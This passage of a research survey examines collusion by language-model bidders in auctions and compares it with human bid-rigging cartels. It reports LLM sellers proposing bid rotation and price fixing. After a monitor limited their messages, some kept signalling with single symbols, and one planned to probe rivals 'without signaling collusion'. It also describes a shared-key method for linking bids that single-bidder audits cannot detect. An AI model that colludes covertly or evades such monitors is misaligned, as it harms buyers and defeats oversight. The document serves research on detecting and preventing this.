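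The table shows how often all suppliers chose the higher price, averaged over 100 repetitions of 100 auctions each. The first row shows the rate expected if each supplier chose its price by tossing a coin.

| Learning method | Two equal suppliers | Five equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 3% |
| D3QN (deep Q-learning) | 16% | 2% |
| MAPPO (policy gradient) | 10% | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 4% | 1% |
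| Epsilon-greedy | 3% | 1% |
| UCB | 58% | 43% |

The exception, UCB, always picks the option whose profit could plausibly be highest given the results so far. It involves little or no chance, so two identical UCB programs with the same past results will tend to make the same choice. The two UCB suppliers chose different prices in only 2% of auctions, so they probably had little data on what undercutting would earn and could compare only the two outcomes in which their prices matched. With five suppliers of unequal strength, UCB's rate fell to 8%.

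Sadoune and colleagues conclude that the lowest-price rule generally resists silent coordination. But their game gives the programs little reason to collude. Competition already yields 77% of the collusive profit, so the threat of returning to it is a weak deterrent. By the same reasoning as for the advertising slot, two equal suppliers need a discount factor of at least 0.7 to keep the higher price, and five need 0.925. Three of the five methods in the table give no weight to future auctions. All five had to learn within 100 auctions, whereas Tai's programs had 100,000. D3QN seems to have learned very little, as its results with five suppliers are close to those of random choice.

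### What messages can settle

Bidders that cannot exchange messages have to work out from past results which price to hold and, if they rotate, whose turn it is to win. A single message can settle both, but the temptation to cheat remains because a supplier that has agreed to quote $71 can still quote $69.

A proposal in a chat log is therefore only the start of explicit collusion. Other bidders have to accept it, and it costs the buyer money only if those bidders act on it.

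*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a simulated exchange where language models act as three buyers and three sellers. In each of eight rounds, the buyers submit sealed bids and the sellers submit sealed asks, which are the prices they want. When the exchange matches a bid with an ask, the buyer and seller trade at the midpoint, so a bid of $90 and an ask of $70 produce a price of $80.

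The prompt tells each model to maximize its total profit. It also offers a chat channel, which it compares to WhatsApp, and explains that a model can stay silent by sending an empty message. The prompt doesn't suggest what to use the chat for. However, it describes the model as purely an execution algorithm and leaves risk checks to another system, which may discourage a model from considering whether a plan is legal.

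In the experiment, OpenAI's o3 read the records of each game and rated the illegality of the models' conduct out of 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. Among the other eleven models, the shares were 23% for GPT-4o, 36% for Claude Opus 4, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71% for DeepSeek R1.

Some of the messages proposed taking turns. "Let's rotate who gets the high bid," Grok 4 wrote to the other sellers, and it named the next two in line. GPT-4o suggested to another seller that GPT-4o ask $70 and win while the other asked $71, and that they then swap. A cartel would plan bid rotation the same way, with a losing bid close enough to the winning one to look serious.

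However, sellers on this exchange give up less by waiting their turn than suppliers in a tender for a single contract, who earn nothing while they wait. If the buyers bid $90, $80 and $70 and all three sellers ask $60, all three can sell, at $75, $70 and $65, and they compete only over who gets the $90 buyer. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed asks of $65, $66 and $67 so that all three sellers would trade at a high price, and the scoring model described that seller's plan as turn-taking too. With three sellers and eight rounds, a full cycle of turns can happen at most twice.

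### What the illegality scores measure

A high score doesn't always indicate a bidding ring. In some games, sellers could message only buyers, and buyers could message only sellers. Claude Opus 4 repeatedly arranged with one buyer to ask $40 against a bid of $64 and trade at $52, which scored 9. DeepSeek R1 told a buyer to bid $50 against its ask of $14 and gave undercutting the other sellers as its aim, which scored 10. Such private deals may break an exchange's rules. But a seller that undercuts its rivals is competing with them, and the buyer in the second deal paid $32, less than the $50 it was willing to bid.

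The midpoint rule encourages such deals because a buyer and a seller can choose their own price by agreeing on the bid and the ask. In a first-price procurement auction, the price is the winning supplier's quote, and the buyer normally has no bid to coordinate. Midpoint clearing is unrealistic, as acknowledged in the write-up.

Using a language model as the judge adds more uncertainty. The judge, o3, was also one of the thirteen contestants, and 51% of its games scored 7 or more. Several games are listed as examples for two different models, which suggests that different models played together. If so, a model's score may depend partly on which models it played with. In one of these games, nearly the same message appears under both Qwen 3 235B and Grok 3 Beta, so the judge may sometimes have credited a message to the wrong model.

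The published results also include only scores and messages, not average prices or profits. They give good reason to believe that many models, when told only to make money and given a chat channel, will propose fixing prices. They don't show how often the others kept to a plan, or how much the buyers lost. The newest model in the experiment, Grok 4, dates from July 2025.

### Messages in a longer double auction

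*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* measures prices and profits as well as talk. Five buyers and five sellers, all running on GPT-4.1 in the main experiment, trade lots of metal over 30 rounds. Each lot costs a seller $80 and is worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent can trade at most one lot per round. After each round, the market matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair trades at the midpoint of its bid and ask. Unlike bidders in a sealed-bid auction, the agents see the bids and asks already in the market before they choose their own.

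The researchers ran ten sessions in which sellers could send each other one message per round, delivered at the start of the next round, and ten sessions without messages. To measure coordination, they had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, score each seller's written reasoning from 1 to 4 without seeing the messages.

Sellers that could exchange messages scored significantly higher, and their asks moved closer together over time. Sellers without messages still expressed some interest in coordinating in their reasoning, but after the first ten rounds they no longer asked for more than the competitive price.

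Written reasoning can be a poor guide to collusion, though. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a study of pricing agents. In that study, the model that colluded most said openly that it intended to cooperate, but its written reasoning was an unreliable account of its decisions. The model with the most reliable reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. Prices and profits are therefore an important check on the coordination scores.

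Dividing the sellers' total profit by their average profit per lot gives a rough count of the lots they sold. Five sellers could have sold at most 150 lots in 30 rounds.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate lots sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
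| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Messages raised the average price by $2.81, but the sellers earned about a quarter less in total. Both differences are uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap for price and for profit ($381 to $521 with messages, $385 to $919 without). Messages may not always reduce profits. In another part of the study, where some buyers ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 sellers that could send messages earned $603, almost as much as the silent ones.

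The researchers treat $90 as the competitive price because it splits the $20 gain from each trade evenly. But the five sellers would accept anything above $80 and the five buyers would pay anything below $100, so $90 is only one of many competitive prices at which all of them could trade. The average price with messages was also barely higher, at $90.52. The stronger evidence of collusion is that the sellers' asks rose and became more alike when they could talk.

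### How collusion can fail to pay

A seller earned $7.71 per lot at a price of $87.71 and $10.52 per lot at $90.52, so the higher price increases sellers' total profit only if they keep at least 73% of their sales. By the rough estimate in the table, they kept only 54%.

The buyers in this market can refuse to trade, unlike an auctioneer who must accept the best offer. A buyer that has seen lots sell for $88 may keep bidding $86 while every seller asks $94. Both sides lose profit in every round without a trade, but each may hold out for the other to give way first. An agreement among the sellers can prolong the standoff by giving each of them a reason not to lower its ask.

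The midpoint rule further reduces the gain from a high ask. If a seller raises its ask by $4 and still finds a buyer at the same bid, the price rises by only $2. If the higher ask exceeds the bid, the seller loses the sale.

Failed trades cost the buyers even more than the sellers. On the same rough estimates, the buyers' combined profit fell from about $980 without messages to about $410 with them. If the number of sales had not fallen, the higher price would have moved only about $220 from the buyers to the sellers, well under half of what the buyers lost. The sellers' profit also fell. If all five pairs had traded at $90 in every round, the sellers would have made $1,500 and the buyers the same.

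Low profits do not show that the sellers were competing, because the sellers may have tried to collude and asked for too much. An investigator who looked only for unusual profits would miss such an attempt, even though it left the buyers worse off.

Sellers might do better with more practice, since they had only 30 rounds. Each prompt gave the current round number and the total, so they knew which round was the last. In theory, a known last round removes the reason to hold prices up, but the sellers tried to coordinate anyway. Language models may therefore cooperate where a perfectly rational bidder would not, in which case the theoretical thresholds don't reliably predict when they will try.

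Collusion can fail in procurement auctions for some of the same reasons as in double auctions. A government can cancel a tender if every quote exceeds its limit, and Tai interprets the maximum quote of 1 as such a limit. But if the buyer urgently needs the job done and all its suppliers belong to the ring, it may have to accept a high price. Sellers that lose money by colluding in a double auction could then profit from the same behavior in a tender.

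### Oversight and pressure from above

In another test, the researchers warned the sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the trading license of any seller that colluded. Another language model, the overseer, scored the messages each round. If it gave the highest score, the program permanently limited every seller to messages of five characters.

The sellers began by openly discussing prices, and the overseer soon imposed the limit. Some sellers kept communicating with single symbols, such as a wavy line that could mean "keep prices the same" and a downward arrow that could mean "lower your asks", which would have helped the buyers. Coordination scores fell, asks became less alike, and the average price dropped to $86.24.

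The price under oversight was close to the $87.71 in sessions without messages, and the intervals for the two prices overlap. Oversight may have worked mainly by making it hard for sellers to talk. The experiment combined a warning, a monitor and a limit on message length, so it can't show which mattered most. The warning may also have made some sellers more careful with their words. One seller planned to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

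Pressure from the company's chief executive had the opposite effect. In some sessions, the prompt included a message from the executive telling the seller to maintain healthy profit margins or be "decommissioned". The sellers' coordination scores were very high from the first round, and the average price rose to $96.26. Adding oversight to this pressure barely changed the price.

It is less clear that the pressure caused collusion. The message also said that management would track the average price of each seller's completed trades. A seller can raise that average on its own by refusing every low offer, even if it then makes few sales. The sellers sold only about 23 lots out of 150 and earned less than those under no pressure. They may have been following a badly designed instruction rather than an agreement, and the researchers suggest that pressure might make sellers reluctant to lower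 prices even without collusion.

In this experiment, the instruction to seek high margins raised prices more than the chat channel did, and a monitor that read only messages could not bring them back down. A company that uses such agents may therefore see an effect similar to price fixing when a manager rewards high margins, even if the manager never asks for it.

More recently, Cahyono (2026) piloted this double auction in *Sticky Collusion*, using GPT-6-Luna agents with seller chat and pressure on margins, to test whether collusion continues after its cause is gone. The test required new agents with no shared history to price competitively, so that any high prices among experienced agents could be attributed to their past. The new agents did not price competitively by default, so Cahyono switched to a task in which two agents check each other's work. The pilot cannot show how much GPT-6-Luna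 colludes, but it gives no reason to assume that newer models start out as competitive sellers.

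## Lost revenue when bidders run on the same model

A seller can lose revenue even if no bidder lowers its average bid. In a first-price auction, the seller is paid only the highest bid. If two firms tend to bid high in the same auctions and low in the same auctions, the seller more often has only low bids to choose from.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that rival firms' bids can be linked when the firms use the same language model. They found only a weak link between the bids of agents that shared a model, and it would cost a seller very little.

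### Why bids that move together lower the price

Suppose two bidders each value an item at 1, and each bids an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Each bidder's average bid is 1/2. The higher of two bids equals their average plus half the gap between them, so the seller's expected revenue is 1/2 plus half the average gap.

| How the two bids are related | Average gap | Expected highest bid |
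|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 0 | 1/2 |
| Independent | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Opposite (one bids b, the other 1 − b) | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The seller's expected revenue is a quarter lower when the bids are always equal than when they are independent, even though each bidder bids just as high in both cases. Each bidder's expected profit rises from 1/6 to 1/4. However each bidder's bids are distributed, the seller's expected revenue is lowest when the bids always rise and fall together.

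Bids also move together for good reasons, such as when an item is worth more than the last one. The seller's loss comes from the part of the bids that neither the item nor the bidders' values explain. If two bidders have independent private values and each always bids half its value, those values fully explain the bids, which cannot move together unless the bidders change how they bid.

The bidders may gain more than the seller loses. In one simulation by Xu and colleagues, linking the random parts of two bids raised the bidders' combined profit by 0.040 and cut the seller's revenue by 0.015. The bidder with the lower value sometimes wins when the random parts are independent, but this happens less often when both bids shift by similar amounts.

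An outside bidder can take the gain instead. Suppose the two bidders in the table face a third bidder who always bids 0.9. When the two bidders' bids become identical, they beat 0.9 less often, and their combined profit falls from 0.0093 to 0.0050. The seller still loses revenue, but only about 0.5%.

### Why rotation can still be profitable

Opposite bids give the seller more than independent ones, because one bid is always at least 1/2. Xu and colleagues conclude that the profitable move is to "bid alike rather than to take turns". This is consistent with the theory of bid rotation, because their result assumes that each bidder's own mix of bids stays fixed, and rotation changes that mix.

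Suppose each of two firms bids $10 for the advertising slot half the time and $0 the other half. If the bids are independent, at least one firm bids $10 in three auctions out of four, so the seller receives $7.50 on average. If the firms take turns bidding $10, the seller receives $10 every time and the firms make no profit.

Bid rotation is profitable for the firms only if even the winning bid is low, as when they take turns winning at $4. A profitable rotation is therefore also bid suppression.

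### Why one bidder's history cannot reveal the link

Xu and colleagues describe how two firms could link their bids on purpose. The firms share a secret key once. Before each auction, the firms' programs each use the key and the auction's public ID to calculate the same random-looking number. Each program mixes this with a random number of its own and converts the result into an adjustment to its bid. The more weight the programs give the shared number, the more closely the bids move together.

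The shared number is new in every auction, so it leaves no pattern over time in either firm's bids. Each firm's adjustments have the same probabilities as if it had drawn them independently.

A test of one bidder cannot detect this link between bids. It uses only one firm's bids and the public facts about each auction, which have the same probability distribution whether or not the firms have linked their bids, so the test's results do too. A test that wrongly flags 5% of independent bidders will also flag 5% of linked ones, however many bids it uses. In simulations of 20,000 auctions with perfectly linked bids, a set of six single-bidder tests raised an alarm only 2% of the time, while a test that compared the two bidders raised one every time.

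The proof requires the shared number to be drawn independently for each auction. If part of it carries over to the next auction, each firm's bids show a pattern over time, which a test of one firm's bids can detect.

The proof also assumes that the test uses only the firm's own bids and public facts. It does not cover audits that check whether a bidder could have earned more by changing its bids in a consistent way, because these need more information. Those audits also failed in the simulations, where independent bidders with equally erratic bids had passed up even more profit than the linked ones.

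In auctions, this conduct can show up in bidders' profits, which rise when their bids move together. Fish and colleagues reported what the GPT-4 bidders earned, so Xu and colleagues overstate the problem for auctions when they say that studies of algorithmic collusion look only at price levels and would therefore miss this conduct. A seller can also see its own revenue fall, but only if it knows what independent bidders would have paid.

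### How closely bids from the same model move together

Two firms that use the same model may not need a secret key, because the model may react to each auction in the same peculiar way for both. To test this, Xu and colleagues gave each of twenty models from nineteen developers three prompts, making sixty bidding agents. The agents bid for the same series of orders in a simulated first-price auction, with 200 rounds at each of five temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is.

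Each order had six features, including its size, its urgency and the number of competing bidders. The researchers used formulas to predict every agent's bids from these features, then measured how the unexplained parts of the bids correlated between agents. The correlation is 1 if two agents' unexplained parts always move together and 0 if they show no tendency to do so. The simplest formula used two of the features. The strictest used all six, with their squares and combinations, and predicted each round's bids using data from other rounds.

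| Temperature | Same model, simplest formula | Same model, strictest formula | Different models, strictest formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.147 | +0.070 | +0.006 |
| 0.3 | +0.110 | +0.053 | +0.0001 |
| 0.6 | +0.066 | +0.009 | +0.002 |
| 1.0 | +0.028 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| 1.4 | +0.028 | −0.004 | −0.001 |

The main result is an average correlation of +0.053 between two agents' unexplained bids at a temperature of 0.3 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078). One agent's unexplained bids therefore account for about 0.3% of the variation in the other's. The correlation varied widely between developers' models, from −0.05 to +0.17.

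With the strictest formula, the correlation is clearly above zero only at temperature 0.3. The estimate at temperature 0 is higher but too uncertain to rule out zero, and from 0.6 upwards the correlation is close to zero. The evidence for a downward trend is stronger, as chance alone would produce a trend this strong only about twice in a thousand tries. A higher temperature therefore seems to weaken the correlation, but it also made the agents' bids more erratic, which a company may not want.

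A better formula might shrink the correlation further. The strictest formula already halves the simplest one's figure at 0.3, and its available inputs included every feature the agents saw. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt, so most of what the formula leaves unexplained must be the model responding to the order in ways the formula is too simple to capture. An auditor with access to the model and the prompt could predict those bids by running the model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that estimates of excess agreement between models can almost vanish, depending on what the analyst treats as independent behavior.

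Agreement between models varies greatly with the task. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name something, such as a letter or a city. When they were rewarded for answering differently from a partner, two copies of the same model still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies did, but more often than people. Agreement fell at higher temperatures, as it did in the auctions.

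In forecasting, even models from different developers make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Xu and colleagues suggest that models agree in forecasting because a forecast, unlike a bid, has a right answer. The correlations are also partly due to how *The Oracle's Fingerprint* measures errors. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would be identical on each question.

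Most of the twenty bidding models were small or are now old, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest current models may behave differently.

### What a correlation of 0.053 costs

Suppose the unexplained parts of two bids follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation s and correlation r, and both bidders have the same average bid m. Half the average gap between the bids is then s√((1 − r)/π), so the expected highest bid is

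m + s × √((1 − r)/π)

This is m + 0.564s for independent bids and m + 0.549s for a correlation of 0.053. The seller loses about 0.015s.

If bids for the advertising slot average $6 and s is $1, the seller's average revenue falls by about one and a half cents, from $6.56 to $6.55. Perfect correlation would reduce it by 56 cents. At a correlation of +0.17, the highest for any developer, the loss would be 5 cents. With five bidders using the same model and a correlation of 0.053, it would be about 3 cents. The loss is smaller if one bidder usually bids much more than the other, because the other bid then rarely affects revenue.

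By comparison, changing one clause in GPT-4's instructions cut the seller's revenue by 22%. On present evidence, suppressed bids are a much greater risk to an auctioneer's revenue than bidders sharing a model.

### The larger losses come from another market

Xu and colleagues also give losses of 4.6% to 10.6% of the seller's revenue, but these figures come from auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, where companies called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their block added next. The researchers analyzed 77,684 bids by 39 builders over 24 days.

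Many builders' bids moved together far more closely than the language models' bids did. The most closely linked 5% of builder pairs had correlations above about 0.9 between the unexplained parts of their bids. That cutoff fell to about 0.5 when the researchers left out pairs that appeared to share an operator or equipment. One operator ran six builder identities, and such links can be lawful. A screen that compares pairs of bidders would have to tolerate correlations this high to avoid accusing too many innocent builders.

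The researchers then calculated what a coalition could take from sellers if its members' bids were linked this strongly.

| Builders in the coalition | Loss at a correlation of 0.499 | Loss at a correlation of 0.905 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46% | 0.92% |
| 3 | 1.81% | 4.34% |
| 5 | 4.57% | 10.56% |

The figures of 4.6% and 10.6% therefore depend on five builders' bids being 9 to 17 times as strongly correlated as those of two agents on the same model. Even with a correlation of 0.905, two builders would reduce sellers' revenue by less than 1%. Nobody has observed such a coalition, and the builders do not run language models. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they connect the two halves of their study by argument, not measurement.

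They describe these losses as similar in size to the 22% price increase reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). The increase was smaller, 7% to 10%, when the pricing agents differed from each other. But the 22% increase came from an experiment with language models, while the coalition is hypothetical.

Using different models would probably remove most of the correlation, but it might not stop firms from keeping prices high. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not meaningfully deter collusion, and the smaller model sometimes followed the larger one's price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) compares markets in which every seller uses the same model with markets that mix DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT models. Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. An auctioneer that required bidders to use different models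 could eliminate a loss of a cent or two but still face a much larger loss from collusion.

### Whether correlated bidding is collusion

Firms that share a secret key to link their bids are colluding explicitly, even if they never communicate again, because they had to agree to share it. It is less clear what to call it when two firms independently choose the same model and their bids happen to move together.

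Many economists would not call it collusion when revenue falls merely because bidders run on the same model. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) quote the standard definition in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, which requires "a reward-punishment scheme" that gives firms a reason to keep prices high. These bidders have no such scheme. They also don't expect each other to react to their bids, so this is not tacit collusion either.

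Correlated bidding of this kind is closer to a shared mistake than to collusion, because bidders who understood what was happening would not want to keep their bids linked. Xu and colleagues show that when two bidders make exactly the same random adjustment, each could earn more by making only half of it. If both do that, each again gains by halving its adjustment, and this continues until they are bidding competitively. By contrast, when two firms share a price of $4, each loses future profit if it departs from the arrangement.

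Others judge collusion by the outcome. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level, and cites the argument that high prices harm consumers whatever strategy produces them. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also think the standard definition may be too narrow. They prove that two sellers can reach near-monopoly prices without threats when one uses a common type of learning algorithm and the other draws its prices from a fixed distribution.

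Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, go further by studying programs that have no information that a rival exists. Two identical programs that make no random choices always end up charging the high price, while programs that keep making some random choices never do so in the long run. The paper's term for these high prices is "naive collusion". Randomness also weakened the link between bids from the same language model. But in naive collusion each seller's own price is too high, whereas two bidders with correlated bids may each bid as much as a competitive bidder would, so that the harm shows only in the auction seller's revenue.

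A company's reason for choosing a model could also matter legally. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two firms that use algorithms to decide which customers get a discount. In one example, both firms earn more with matching algorithms that are right 60% of the time than with independent ones that are right 72% of the time. Jo and colleagues argue that deliberately choosing a worse model to match a rival's could be evidence of illegal collusion, while choosing the best model available would not be. At a correlation of 0.053, a bidder would have little reason to accept a worse model.

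US law has so far been lenient towards companies that independently choose the same software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Judge Bea, 2025), a federal appeals court held that higher prices after Las Vegas hotels independently licensed the same pricing software were not enough to support an antitrust claim. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the software passed confidential information between the hotels. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

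The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may be able to remedy harmful coordination through a market investigation without showing that the companies reached any understanding, according to its *AI and collusion* (2026).

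## How the patterns compare with human bid-rigging cartels

Courts and economists have worked out how several human cartels chose their winners, shared the profit and dealt with cheats. Language models have sometimes produced cartel-like prices, but few experiments have checked whether they did so through similar arrangements.

### Taking turns by the phase of the moon

In the 1950s, more than 30 American makers of electrical equipment conspired to fix prices in 20 product lines, with annual sales approaching $2 billion by the end of the decade. These figures come from *Does Collusion Pay... Does Antitrust Work?* (Lean, Ogur and Rogers, 1984), a study for the US Federal Trade Commission.

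General Electric, Westinghouse and three other companies rotated the low bid among themselves, using the phase of the moon on the date of a tender to determine which company would submit it. The others bid slightly more. The Ohio Attorney General's *The Legal Side of the Moon* (2017) estimates that the scheme lasted seven years and covered more than $175 million of bids a year.

Once the companies had agreed on the timetable, each could look up whose turn it was without contacting the others. But the timetable didn't set the prices they would quote, and they still met 25 times in about a year.

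Other groups in the industry didn't need to take turns submitting the low bid. Lean and colleagues cite research on sealed-bid markets in which small groups of conspirators tended to rotate the low bid, while larger groups tended to quote identical prices. Near-identical quotes eventually made the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public buyer, suspicious enough to alert the Justice Department. Some executives then testified in return for immunity. According to *Corporations*, TIME's report on the 1961 sentencing, the judge fined 29 companies a total of $1.8 million and sent seven executives to jail for 30 days each.

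The conspiracy's effect on prices is still uncertain. As a share of sales, profits across eight product lines in the late 1950s were about two percentage points higher than Lean and colleagues' model would otherwise predict. The difference was more than ten points for circuit breakers, but profits on turbine generators were lower than predicted. An earlier simulation had put the conspiracy's effect on turbine prices at about 9%. Manufacturers argued that members cheated too often for the meetings to raise prices. In 1955, prices fell sharply in what the industry called a "white sale", and at least some of the groups stopped meeting.

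General Electric later adopted pricing policies that made coordination possible without meetings. In 1963 it published a simpler price book for turbine generators and promised that any discount would also apply to orders from the previous six months, which made discounts expensive for the company. Westinghouse soon adopted similar policies. The Justice Department found no evidence of a conspiracy, but it regarded the policies as a way to keep both companies at the same price and got the companies to accept a ban on them. The policies are a closer human parallel to agents that bid without communicating than the moon timetable is, although they relied on public announcements.

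### Choosing a winner for public works

A ring can also choose a winner without a fixed order. *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions* (Porter and Zona, 1993) studied state highway contracts on Long Island, where several ring members bid on most jobs, but only one bid seriously and the others submitted cover bids. The study found no bid rotation scheme. Costs helped explain how outside firms' bids ranked, but not how the ring's losing bids ranked.

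Bidding rings for paving work in the Japanese city of Ibaraki seem to have rotated wins without a strict order. *Collusion in Repeated Procurement Auction* (Ishii, 2006) estimated that they favored firms that had waited longer since their last win and had won less money.

Collusion in Japanese public works may have been very common. In *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022) examined about 42,000 national government construction auctions worth about $40 billion. They identified more than 1,000 firms whose bids were inconsistent with competition, and those firms had won about 37% of the projects. This evidence comes from bidding patterns, and courts had not necessarily found all these firms guilty. In December 2025, Japan's competition authority ordered Central Japan Railway and five consulting firms to stop rigging bids for bridge inspections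 (Sakamaki, *JR Central, five consulting firms sanctioned in Japan for bid-rigging*, 2025).

### Sharing contracts or money

American schools buy milk through many separate contracts that come up each year, so the same dairies often bid against each other. Pesendorfer (2000), in *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions*, compared a ring of ten firms in Florida with one of seven firms around Dallas and Fort Worth. All 17 firms pleaded guilty. Each ring won about 80% of the contracts, but the rings divided them among their members differently.

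The Texas firms divided the market. The existing supplier kept its contract 79% of the time, and a ring member that lost one district typically gained another the same year. The largest winner's share of contracts never changed by more than about three percentage points from one year to the next.

In Florida, ring members kept only 35% of the contracts they already held. One member won a third of all contracts in 1982 and about 1% in 1983. A firm would be unlikely to accept such a bad year without compensation, and an indictment described payments to a conspirator for submitting rigged bids. Pesendorfer found no legal evidence of such payments in Texas.

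A ring whose members cannot pay each other can still share contracts efficiently if there are enough contracts. In a simple method described by Pesendorfer, each member ranks the contracts by preference, and each contract goes to the member that ranked it highest. A member gains nothing by exaggerating, because moving one contract up its list moves another down. With many contracts and unrelated costs, the ring's profit approaches the maximum. The ring of Texas dairies had about 136 contracts a year to share, though the rules it actually used are unknown.

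The Texas ring also raised prices on contracts it did not win. *A Study of Umbrella Damages from Bid-Rigging* (Caoui, 2021) found that the largest dairy outside the ring bid higher where the ring operated than where it did not. That dairy could do this without knowing about the ring, because it could see from published bids that it had room to charge more. When it won, schools paid an estimated 1.6% to 6.4% more than they would have under competition.

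### A private auction before the public one

Eleven New York stamp dealers used a knockout, an auction among themselves, to decide who would buy each lot. In *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel*, Asker (2010) analyzed a year of their records, covering more than 1,700 lots. The dealers sent sealed bids to a taxi driver they employed. The highest bidder won the right to the lot, and that bid became the most the ring would pay in the public auction, where the price rose until only one bidder remained. The other members agreed not to bid in the public auction.

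In June 1997 the ring bought one lot at Sotheby's for $6,750. The winner of the knockout then had to pay the members whose bids had exceeded that price.

| Dealer | Knockout bid | Side payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | Pays $625 |
| G | $8,000 | Receives $437.50 |
| B | $7,500 | Receives $187.50 |
| J | $5,100 | None |

Dealer B's bid was $750 above the public price. Dealer A kept half of that, and B and G split the rest. Dealer G had bid $500 more than B, so A kept another $250 and paid G $250. The dealers added up what they owed each other and settled every quarter.

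The side payments also encouraged dealers to bid more in the knockout than they thought a lot was worth, because a higher losing bid brought a larger payment. Asker estimates that a dealer who valued a lot at $800 would bid about $877. The ring therefore sometimes overpaid at the public auction, which could benefit the seller but deprive outside bidders of lots they would otherwise have won.

Cheating was difficult because the ring's agent usually did the public bidding. Asker found no record of a dealer losing the knockout and then bidding in public. In its early years the ring expelled one member for not paying his debts and another for seeming interested only in the side payments. The ring lasted at least 15 years, until a dealer outside it alerted the authorities.

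### What the cartels cost

Caoui estimates that the Texas milk ring raised prices by 6.2%. Asker's estimates imply that sellers lost an average of 3% to 4% on lots that the stamp ring won. The price was lower than it would have been under competition in 27% of those auctions, by an average of 17%. Asker's estimates come from lots on which exactly two ring members had bid in the knockout, so they may not apply to lots that attracted more members.

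The seller's loss was much larger in the GPT-4 auctions of Fish and colleagues, where changing one clause in the prompt cut revenue by 22%. The two GPT-4 bidders had no outside competition and always valued the item equally, so competing with each other would have left them almost no profit. The stamp dealers faced outside bidders on every lot. The larger loss therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 is better at colluding than the dealers. Human rings can also cause large losses. Asker cites an estimate that a ring of real-estate buyers lowered prices by up to 32%.

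### People who bid without talking

The fairest human comparison for language models that do not communicate is with laboratory subjects who bid repeatedly and cannot communicate. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, in *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, found that such bidders often kept prices low in ascending auctions with several items. Competitive bidding was also an equilibrium, but it paid the bidders less.

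This shows that people can coordinate silently in auctions more complicated than the one GPT-4 faced. But an ascending auction makes coordination easier in some ways. Suppose two bidders each leave one item to the other. If one starts bidding on both, the other can retaliate before the auction ends. In a sealed-bid auction, bidders can't see each other's bids in time to do this, and with only one item for sale, they can't each take something in the same round.

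Fish and colleagues did not run their auction with people, so it is unclear whether people would respond to the change in wording as strongly as GPT-4 did.

People who can talk to each other collude much more effectively when they can also pay each other. Agranov and Yariv (2017), in *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, ran one-shot sealed-bid auctions and found that talking alone lowered prices only slightly. When bidders could also transfer money, more than 70% of auctions ended at about the minimum price, even though their promises were not binding. Language-model sellers in a double auction also raised prices only slightly through messages alone. They couldn't make side payments, so the experiment may understate how much they could raise prices if they could.

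People, like language models, can try to collude and do it badly. In the experiment reported in *The Effect of Collusion* (2017), participants could compete or join a ring with a knockout, and a large majority joined. In theory, the ring should have made the item more likely to go to the bidder who valued it most, but it made this less likely.

### Humans and language models compared

The table covers sealed-bid, Dutch and double auctions. It separates what language models have proposed from what they have carried out.

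| Feature | Human cartels | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the winner | Timetable, past wins, fixed territory or knockout | Proposed turns, only with a chat channel |
| Sharing the gains | Contracts or cash | Proposed turns and prices at which all could sell, only with a chat channel; cash not tested |
| Noticing and punishing cheats | Control of members' bids, expulsion, possibly price wars | Not tested directly |
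| Handling outsiders | Outbidding, threats, payments or toleration | Not tested |
| Submitting cover bids | Common in sealed tenders | Proposed, only with a chat channel |
| Leaving a record | Faxes, testimony and bids | Notes and reasoning with or without chat; messages only with it |

The evidence on how models choose which of them will win is weakest when they cannot communicate. The closest result to rotation without communication comes from a pricing game in which the prompt described the scheme and a planning program chose the moves.

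Punishment is the most important feature still to test. An experimenter could replace one bidder with a program that raises its bids for a few rounds and then returns to its old bids. If the language model raised its bids in response and later lowered them, it would resemble a cartel member punishing a cheat, but it might only be reacting to losing.

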